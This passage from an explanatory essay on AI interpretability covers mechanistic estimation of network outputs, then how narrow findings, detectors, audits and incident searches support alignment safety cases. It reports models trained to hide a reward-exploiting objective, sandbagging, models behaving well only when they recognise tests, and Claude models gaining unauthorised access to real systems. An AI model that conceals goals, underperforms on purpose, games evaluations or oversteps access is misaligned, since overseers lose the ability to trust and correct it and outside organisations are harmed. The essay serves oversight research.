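If a₀ and a₁ were equal in those last two wedges, Δ would change sign exactly where x₀ = x₁ and the network would never be wrong. Since the two coefficients differ by about one part in 2¹¹, the network should be wrong about once in 2π × 2¹¹ tries, or roughly 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Almost nothing is left unexplained, so the total surprise is about 40 bits. The center considers it plausible that this matches the optimisation, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The center did not measure this, so "full understanding"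 is less certain here than it was for the circuit.

Checking every wedge is close to using a lookup table. This is acceptable here because there are few wedges, but their number grows exponentially with depth. In a deeper network, the checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain, and the weights set an upper limit on how much optimisation there could have been. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

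The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, and the researchers worked out what five of them do. One approximately stores the largest positive number so far, ignoring the latest. Two others compute a similar maximum with one earlier number left out, then subtract the latest number. Such features are useful for the task, because a handmade network that uses ten of them reaches 99%.

But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that are hard to interpret, and the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one. They also had no way to account for their approximation errors, which grow as the neurons become more complex. The explanation therefore does not lead to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, so the center calls it incomplete. As with the NOT gates, researchers can know several facts about a network and still be unable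 to explain its performance.

### Error for a given amount of computing

Total surprise is hard to calculate, so the center increasingly uses a simpler standard. It measures the squared error of an estimate at a given computing budget and compares it with the error of random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results.

Running the 432-parameter network on 1,000 random inputs gives an estimate of its accuracy that is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much computing should do at least as well. An empty explanation fails this test badly. Someone who knew only that the network chooses among ten positions might estimate its accuracy at 10%, which is 85 points too low. Even an estimate from a single run, which is always 0% or 100%, has a typical (root-mean-square) error of only 21 points.

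An estimate for one network could also be right by chance. The center therefore recommends averaging the squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, or over networks trained from different random seeds. It says matching random sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough, though still easier than fully understanding the network.

#### The matching sampling principle

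The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do as well as sampling, given the right explanation. In more detail, for every network architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ. For any tolerance ε, G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and satisfies

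$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The network's input has two random parts, c and x. The estimator receives c, called the context, and must estimate the network's average output over all values of x. The right-hand side is the squared error of a sampling estimate based on 1/ε² runs.

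The random context c rules out a trivial explanation. An earlier version of the conjecture had no context, so π could just contain the network's average output and G could return it. With a random context, π would need a separate answer for each value of c. If c has 100 binary digits, that is 2¹⁰⁰ answers, far too many for the permitted length of π.

G must also be mechanistic, which the center admits it cannot define formally. Roughly, G may never generalize from inputs it has checked to inputs it has not. Suppose a function has a million possible inputs, a rough argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and the output is 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001, unless an explanation gave a reason to expect the same output on the other inputs.

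The argument for the conjecture is that if an average differs from the best guess by more than chance allows, some structure must explain the difference. Suppose a circuit with 100 binary inputs outputs 1 for 49% of input combinations, when a rough argument gives 50%. Detecting this difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If an explanation shows that only the first ten inputs matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of their values and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the work.

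The advantage is larger for rare events. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but an estimator that uses the conditions' independence needs only about three million.

### Wide random networks and the estimation contest

Most of the progress so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with n neurons per layer and normally distributed inputs. Their method estimates the average output without running the network. It calculates statistics called cumulants for each layer, using the cumulants of the previous layer. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, second-order ones are their variances and covariances,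 and higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution.

Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional to only n/ε² if the number of layers stays fixed and ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

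With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by running time, the algorithms often did worse than sampling, partly because nobody had optimised them for the hardware.

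The method did especially well on rare events. In one test, it estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeded 3, the threshold for the neuron to be active. With about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million. At such low probabilities, sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than always guessing zero.

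This is strong evidence that assuming no further structure works well when there is none. But a network with random weights has no learned structure for an explanation to describe, so the algorithm doesn't use one. The results therefore don't show how much an explanation would help with a trained network.

The same is true of the problems for which Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, developed estimates that compete with sampling. One is estimating the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. The center had also conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. In December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this holds for several problems, including random formulas, but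 not in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. It doesn't refute the original principle, which only requires matching sampling.

#### The contest

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed computing budget. The score was the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used. The multiplier could not fall below one half, so an inaccurate estimate could not win by using very little computation. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the organisers "strongly expect" the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

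The networks in Phase 1 had 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant-based methods more competitive.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a contestant's summary compiled with help from a language model, so its figures deserve some caution. It reports that one team reduced the cumulant method's error at 32 layers by 77% compared with the published version that tracks third-order cumulants. On the same networks, the improved method still had about eight times the error of a method that runs the network on carefully spaced inputs.

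Phase 1 shows that the known sampling-free methods lose their advantage in deep networks, which are the ones people want explained. The organisers' expectation could still be right, because it concerns the best possible algorithm, not the best that contestants found in a few weeks. Some of the leading sampling methods used the weights, for instance to skip neurons that were almost never active, so knowledge of a network's internals can help without replacing sampling.

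### Reference classes, readers and trained networks

A count of bits depends on the reference class, meaning the alternatives the researcher considers possible and their probabilities. The circuit example assumes that AND and OR gates are equally common. If three quarters of gates were ORs, noticing that the final gate is an OR would add only 0.4 bits, but finding an AND opposite an OR would be more surprising and add 1.4 bits for each of the seven pairs. The full explanation would then total about 25 bits instead of 23.

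This explanation would still be much better than a lookup table after such a change, but the difference between 107.25 and 107.17 bits is too small to mean much. Trained networks have no agreed reference class, and the figure of 40 bits for the 10-parameter network depends on treating each sign as a coin toss. Minimum description length has a similar problem, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number could easily exceed 40.

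A second objection is that a good score does not mean anyone can understand the explanation. The Alignment Research Center accepts this. In its plan, the explanation is written in a formal language and may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. An algorithm would use it to produce an estimate, which could be enough to predict how often a system will fail but would not help a rejected loan applicant understand the decision.

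The matching sampling principle also does not require the estimator to check whether the explanation is true. The proposed safeguard is that the procedure for finding explanations should lead to accurate estimates on average over many training runs. This is weaker protection against false explanations than compact proofs offer.

The most serious problem is that the methods do not yet work for ordinary trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) explains that the cumulant method tracks only the simplest departures from a normal distribution. Training can make particular complicated departures much more important, so the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. The center hopes to build up this advice during training, updating it whenever the weights change.

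*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, reports that the center did not yet fully understand, for even one non-trivial problem, how to describe a system's structure and use the description in an estimate. The researcher writes that continued failure on simple examples "will be a huge red flag". The theory also mostly assumes inputs from a known mathematical distribution, whereas researchers know the distribution of people's questions to a chatbot only through examples.

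The researcher gives another reason for following the training process instead of analysing the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them would be hopeless, but someone who had recorded the structure as it formed during training might still have a usable explanation. The center's conjecture allows the search for that explanation to use about as much computing as training, which would roughly double the computing needed to produce a model.

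## What a narrow, reliable finding supports in an alignment argument

Nobody can yet explain a whole language model, but researchers have found many particular mechanisms inside such models. Developers want to use these findings when they argue that a model is aligned, meaning roughly that it doesn't pursue goals its developers would reject. A finding could support three different claims in such an argument:

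- existence: the model contains a certain mechanism;
- importance: the mechanism affects a certain behaviour;
- absence: the model contains no mechanism that would lead it to cause serious harm.

One clear example can show that a mechanism exists in a model. Showing that the mechanism matters also requires an intervention, because a model may carry information that it never uses. Wang and colleagues showed both for the name movers in GPT-2 small, using sentences from 15 templates. Their conclusion is limited to sentences like those, but a narrow study was enough to support it.

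A claim that something is absent from a model also covers the parts that researchers haven't examined. The backup heads can copy the name too, so anyone who had concluded that only the name movers could do so would have been wrong, however good the evidence about the name movers was.

### Where the claims enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses two ways to make one for misalignment risk. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, and a control argument is that the safeguards around the model would stop it. Neither requires proof that the model has no harmful goal, but a developer who argues that the model would not try to cause harm needs that absence claim.

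Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines all of these. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, and six of them show how much of the argument concerns absence:

| Claim, in brief | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Absence of hidden abilities |
| Known misalignment will cause little harm | Importance of faults already found |
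| Unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely | Absence of harmful goals |
| Unknown severe misalignment limited to certain contexts will cause little harm | Rarity or mildness of faults that tests may not trigger |
| Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm | Control |
| The threat modelling is sufficient | Absence of routes to harm that nobody listed |

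A narrow finding about a model's internals is most useful for known misalignment. If researchers find the mechanism behind a fault, they may be able to predict when it will recur and build a monitor for it. It is much harder to use such a finding to support a claim about unknown, pervasive misalignment.

Anthropic gives four reasons for that claim. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experience with adversarially designed training processes and the particular processes used for these models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes that it is "very unlikely" overall. Whether several moderate reasons justify a stronger conclusion depends on how likely they are to fail together.

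### Alarms and silence from a narrow detector

As a made-up example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal, and a developer has a detector that covers only some kinds of harmful goal, perhaps because the developer built it from examples of those kinds. The detector flags 95% of models with the kinds of goal it covers. It also flags 2% of harmless models and 2% of models with harmful goals it doesn't cover.

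If the detector covers 30% of kinds, then among 1,000 such models:

- 30 have a harmful goal that the detector covers, and it flags 28.5 of them on average;
- 70 have a harmful goal that it doesn't cover, and it flags 1.4 of them;
- 900 have no harmful goal, and it flags 18 of them.

Of the 47.9 alarms, 29.9 are for models with harmful goals, so an alarm raises the probability that a model has harmful goals from 10% to about 62%. But 70.1 of the 952.1 models without an alarm also have harmful goals, so the absence of an alarm lowers that probability only to about 7.4%.

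In general, let p be the prior probability of a harmful goal and c the share of kinds covered. The probability of an alarm when there is a harmful goal is q = 0.95c + 0.02(1 − c), and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{p\,(1-q) + 0.98\,(1-p)}.$$

| Share of kinds covered | Probability of a harmful goal after silence | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
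| 30% | 7.4% | 62% |
| 60% | 4.6% | 76% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 83% |
| 100% | 0.6% | 84% |

Making a narrow detector more accurate adds little support to the claim that a goal is absent. Even if it caught every goal of the kinds it covers and never gave a false alarm, a result with no alarm at 30% coverage would still leave a 7.2% probability that a goal is present. An alarm would, however, be conclusive. To bring that probability below 1% when there is no alarm, the original detector would need to cover about 96% of the kinds of goal.

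Coverage here means the probability that a harmful goal, if the model has one, is of a kind the detector covers. A detector that covers nine of ten listed kinds has less than 90% coverage if the tenth is the most likely. The developer may also be unsure of the coverage. If 30% and 100% seem equally likely, the calculation uses their average, 65%. The probability that the model has a harmful goal when the detector finds nothing is then 4.1%, compared with 0.6% under full coverage.

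A low prior can also make a detector look more useful than it is. If the probability of a harmful goal was 1% before the test, a negative result from the detector with 30% coverage lowers it to 0.7%. A developer could then accurately report a risk below 1%, but nearly all of that confidence would come from what the developer assumed before testing. A safety case should therefore state the probability before and after the test.

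If an alarm from a narrow detector indicates a 62% chance that a model has a harmful goal, that would justify delaying the release and investigating, even though the developer understands only a small part of the model. Such a detector can therefore be worth running even if the absence of an alarm adds little to a safety case.

### Detectors that share blind spots

Using several narrow detectors might seem to solve the problem. Suppose a developer has three detectors like the first, each covering 30% of kinds, and their errors on any given model are independent. The result depends on which kinds they cover:

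| How the three detectors overlap | Kinds covered by at least one | After silence from all three | After at least one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cover the same kinds | 30% | 7.2% | 39% |
| Overlap as chance would have it | 66% | 3.9% | 55% |
| No overlap | 90% | 1.6% | 62% |

Treating the three silences as independent evidence would give 3.9%. If the detectors all cover the same kinds, the correct figure is 7.2%, hardly better than with one detector. Using more detectors also raises the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless model from 2% to 5.9%, so an alarm is less convincing here than from a single detector with the same coverage.

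A less capable detector can therefore be more valuable if it covers kinds that the first detector doesn't. Adding a second detector for the same 30% of kinds lowers the probability when no detector fires from 7.4% to 7.2%. Adding one that covers only 10% of kinds, none of which the first detector covers, lowers it to 6.4%.

Real detectors could share blind spots if developers build them from the same examples of bad behaviour or run them all in tests that the model can recognise. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, its answers, its written reasoning and perhaps its activations could all look harmless for the same reason. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report, noting that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is in a test) may be more common than the company believes.

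### Planting a goal and looking for it

Researchers can estimate how often an audit succeeds by planting a harmful goal in a model and asking people to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The group also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

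Three of the four teams found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, their success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without this access failed. The teams also used behavioural tests alongside interpretability tools, so the result doesn't measure what the interpretability tools could have achieved alone.

The exercise is good evidence that an audit can show that a model has a hidden objective. It gives much less support for concluding from an audit that a model has none. The exercise involved one objective in one model, so it measured detection for a single kind of goal. Because that model did have a hidden objective, the exercise could not measure how often the teams would have reported a problem in a harmless model.

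Auditors did worse in another exercise, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which they looked for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. A low score from such a model looks much like a low score from a weak one. *AuditBench* (2026) describes black-box access, which lets auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs, as insufficient to identify the sandbagging models.

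*AuditBench* extends these exercises to 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Its developers varied how they planted the behaviours and how strongly they trained the models to conceal them. They point out that a model that reveals its hidden behaviour when asked is trivial to detect and a poor stand-in for concealed misalignment. Direct questioning is therefore a natural baseline for any auditing tool. If it finds the planted behaviour as often as an interpretability method does, the method has added nothing on that model.

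Testing many behaviours, unlike a single exercise, shows how much detection varies between kinds of behaviour. But researchers still choose all the behaviours. A tool that found all 14 would have high sensitivity, like the 95% in the example, but its coverage of the goals that might arise in ordinary training would still be unknown. Varying the planted behaviours helps to estimate that coverage only to the extent that they resemble the ones that arise on their own.

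### Searching for incidents

A developer can also look for harm that has already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search and how its scope changed the result. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

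Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, and found a fourth incident among them.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

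Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, because a search that missed them could not be trusted to find others. But four cases are too few to show that the search catches most incidents. Even if they were a random sample of all incidents, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. They were also very similar, since all came from tests built by the same outside partner. The wider search makes it much less likely that Anthropic missed another incident of this kind, but it provides weaker evidence about incidents that leave none of the signs the first stage looked for.

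### What developers and reviewers have concluded

Developers also report evidence from inside their models in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported suppressing internal representations associated with recognising a test. It used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations or subtracts it. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, which weakened a claim that misbehaviour was absent. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum review, cites the result as proof that even simple tools can reveal behaviour that elaborate methods miss.

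The finding supports the claims that the model represents something like "this is a test" and that this representation affects its behaviour. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests may therefore have depended on recognising them. Anthropic still considered the model better aligned than its predecessors, but that judgement also relied on many behavioural tests. The steering experiment alone could not have supported it, because other representations might have similar effects.

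Anthropic's overall conclusions have become slightly less confident. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". An outside reader's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company has since raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

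Outside reviewers have mostly questioned the tests rather than the ratings. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which evaluation awareness could reduce. As in the detector example, when an assessment is less sensitive, finding nothing is weaker evidence that nothing is there.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

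So METR agreed with the rating largely because of an inability argument, but rejected the idea that Anthropic had established the absence of harmful goals. Inability arguments weaken as models become more capable, so unless safeguards improve enough to compensate, developers will need better evidence that their models have no harmful goals.

The review has a narrow scope. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Access to training data made the difference between success and failure in the exercise by Marks and colleagues, and a review based on a written report gives reviewers no comparable access.

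### How much understanding safety requires

Researchers disagree about what to do while absence claims remain hard to support. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They now choose problems that seem important for making advanced AI safe and track progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for those problems. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if these fail.

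Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports the view behind this change, which is that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead because Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. If so, waiting for a complete explanation would mean getting no help from interpretability.

Proxy tasks protect against several trivial explanations that pass faithfulness tests. An explanation that is too vague to be wrong won't help anyone detect sandbagging, and trying simple methods first provides a baseline. A good result on a task is also direct evidence of importance. But a task must specify the problem in advance, which makes tasks hard to use for absence claims, since those concern problems that nobody has specified.

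*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the pragmatic approach but warns that Goodhart's law also applies to proxy tasks, which may drift from their goals as researchers optimise for them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more hostile, arguing that when a field scores work by both understanding and successful interventions, interventions crowd out understanding. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which it considers a failure on both counts because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the description may be false.

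A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a different objection, that researchers can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a reason for some people to keep doing basic research, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide whether to release a model this year. Nanda and colleagues do allow curiosity-driven projects if researchers limit the time they spend and eventually validate the results on a task.

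The Alignment Research Center takes the ambitious view. It hopes to use knowledge of a model's structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, then train the model to reduce that estimate. The estimate is supposed to include failures that no one has observed, in tests or elsewhere, so this approach addresses absence much more directly than proxy tasks do.

The center also provides some of the clearest evidence of how far away this is, since it has not fully understood a network with 432 parameters. It thinks the ambitious side of the field has invested too little in fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with "partially understanding incredibly complex models". Even a successful estimate would depend on a description of the inputs that the model will receive, so a failure that is rare under that description may be common if people use the model differently.

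A safety case doesn't always need a full understanding of the model. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its goals are, and a good enough safeguard would work even if no one had identified the model's goals. The view that safety requires full understanding is most persuasive for highly capable models that could evade safeguards, because the case for their safety has to rest on what they would choose to do.

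A third position is that interpretability is one layer of protection among several. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes three approaches and the limits of each: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which people or systems search for failures. Barez and colleagues likewise call the study of mechanisms one method among many, and list false confidence from partial understanding as one of its risks.

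The case for the layered position depends on the layers missing different failures. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests and training are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to conceal its real goals. A method that examines internals might detect this when behavioural tests can't. But developers can lose this advantage if they build and check the internal method using only behaviour they already know how to produce. The layered position is the most useful guide for current decisions, provided that developers test whether the layers miss the same failures instead of just counting layers.

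### What a claim should disclose

Readers can't judge coverage or overlap unless researchers report them in a comparable way. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how the same kind of small network carries out group operations. Peer review did not resolve the conflict. Wu and colleagues later turned explanations of these networks into proofs and showed that both accounts were partly right but hard to compare because their methods differed.

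Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can add replications, criticisms and negative results to a published study at any time. The community would turn lessons from these discussions into guidelines, and a tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If a later study undermined one experiment, readers could see which conclusions relied on it. The proposal follows precedents such as the minimum reporting standard for microarray experiments in biology.

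Lan and colleagues give examples of good practice that guard against several ways an uninformative explanation can score well. They say researchers should compare their results with those for a random model, test on random or complete sets of data, and report the cases that failed. Researchers should also measure recall for a learned feature that supposedly represents a concept, since this can reveal instances of the concept that the feature misses because of absorption. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to set minimum requirements without certifying that a study is correct.

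In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees a similar problem in companies' claims about whole systems. She thinks it is premature to talk of independent auditors verifying these claims, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

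For claims based on a model's internals, a useful standard would cover scope, baseline and remainder, meaning whatever the explanation or search leaves out. The details depend on the kind of claim:

| Disclosure | A mechanism matters | No harmful mechanism exists |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model version, inputs, behaviour and type of intervention | The kinds of harm that the search could detect, and the conditions in which it ran |
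| Baseline | The score of an empty explanation and of a random one of equal size | The estimated risk before the search, the false alarm rate and the results of simpler methods |
| Remainder | The behaviour left unexplained, including the worst cases | The kinds of harm not tested, the data not searched and the blind spots shared with other evidence |

Anthropic's account of its incident search gives the number and sources of the transcripts, describes the signs the first stage looked for, and reports that the search found the known incidents again. A fuller account would also include an estimate of how often the first stage misses an incident, made, for example, by having people read a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts it did not flag.

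Evidence that a developer leaves out can change a reader's conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, and came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If some details must stay private for security reasons, the developer can still state what kind of evidence is missing and let an outside reviewer say whether it strengthens or weakens the public case.
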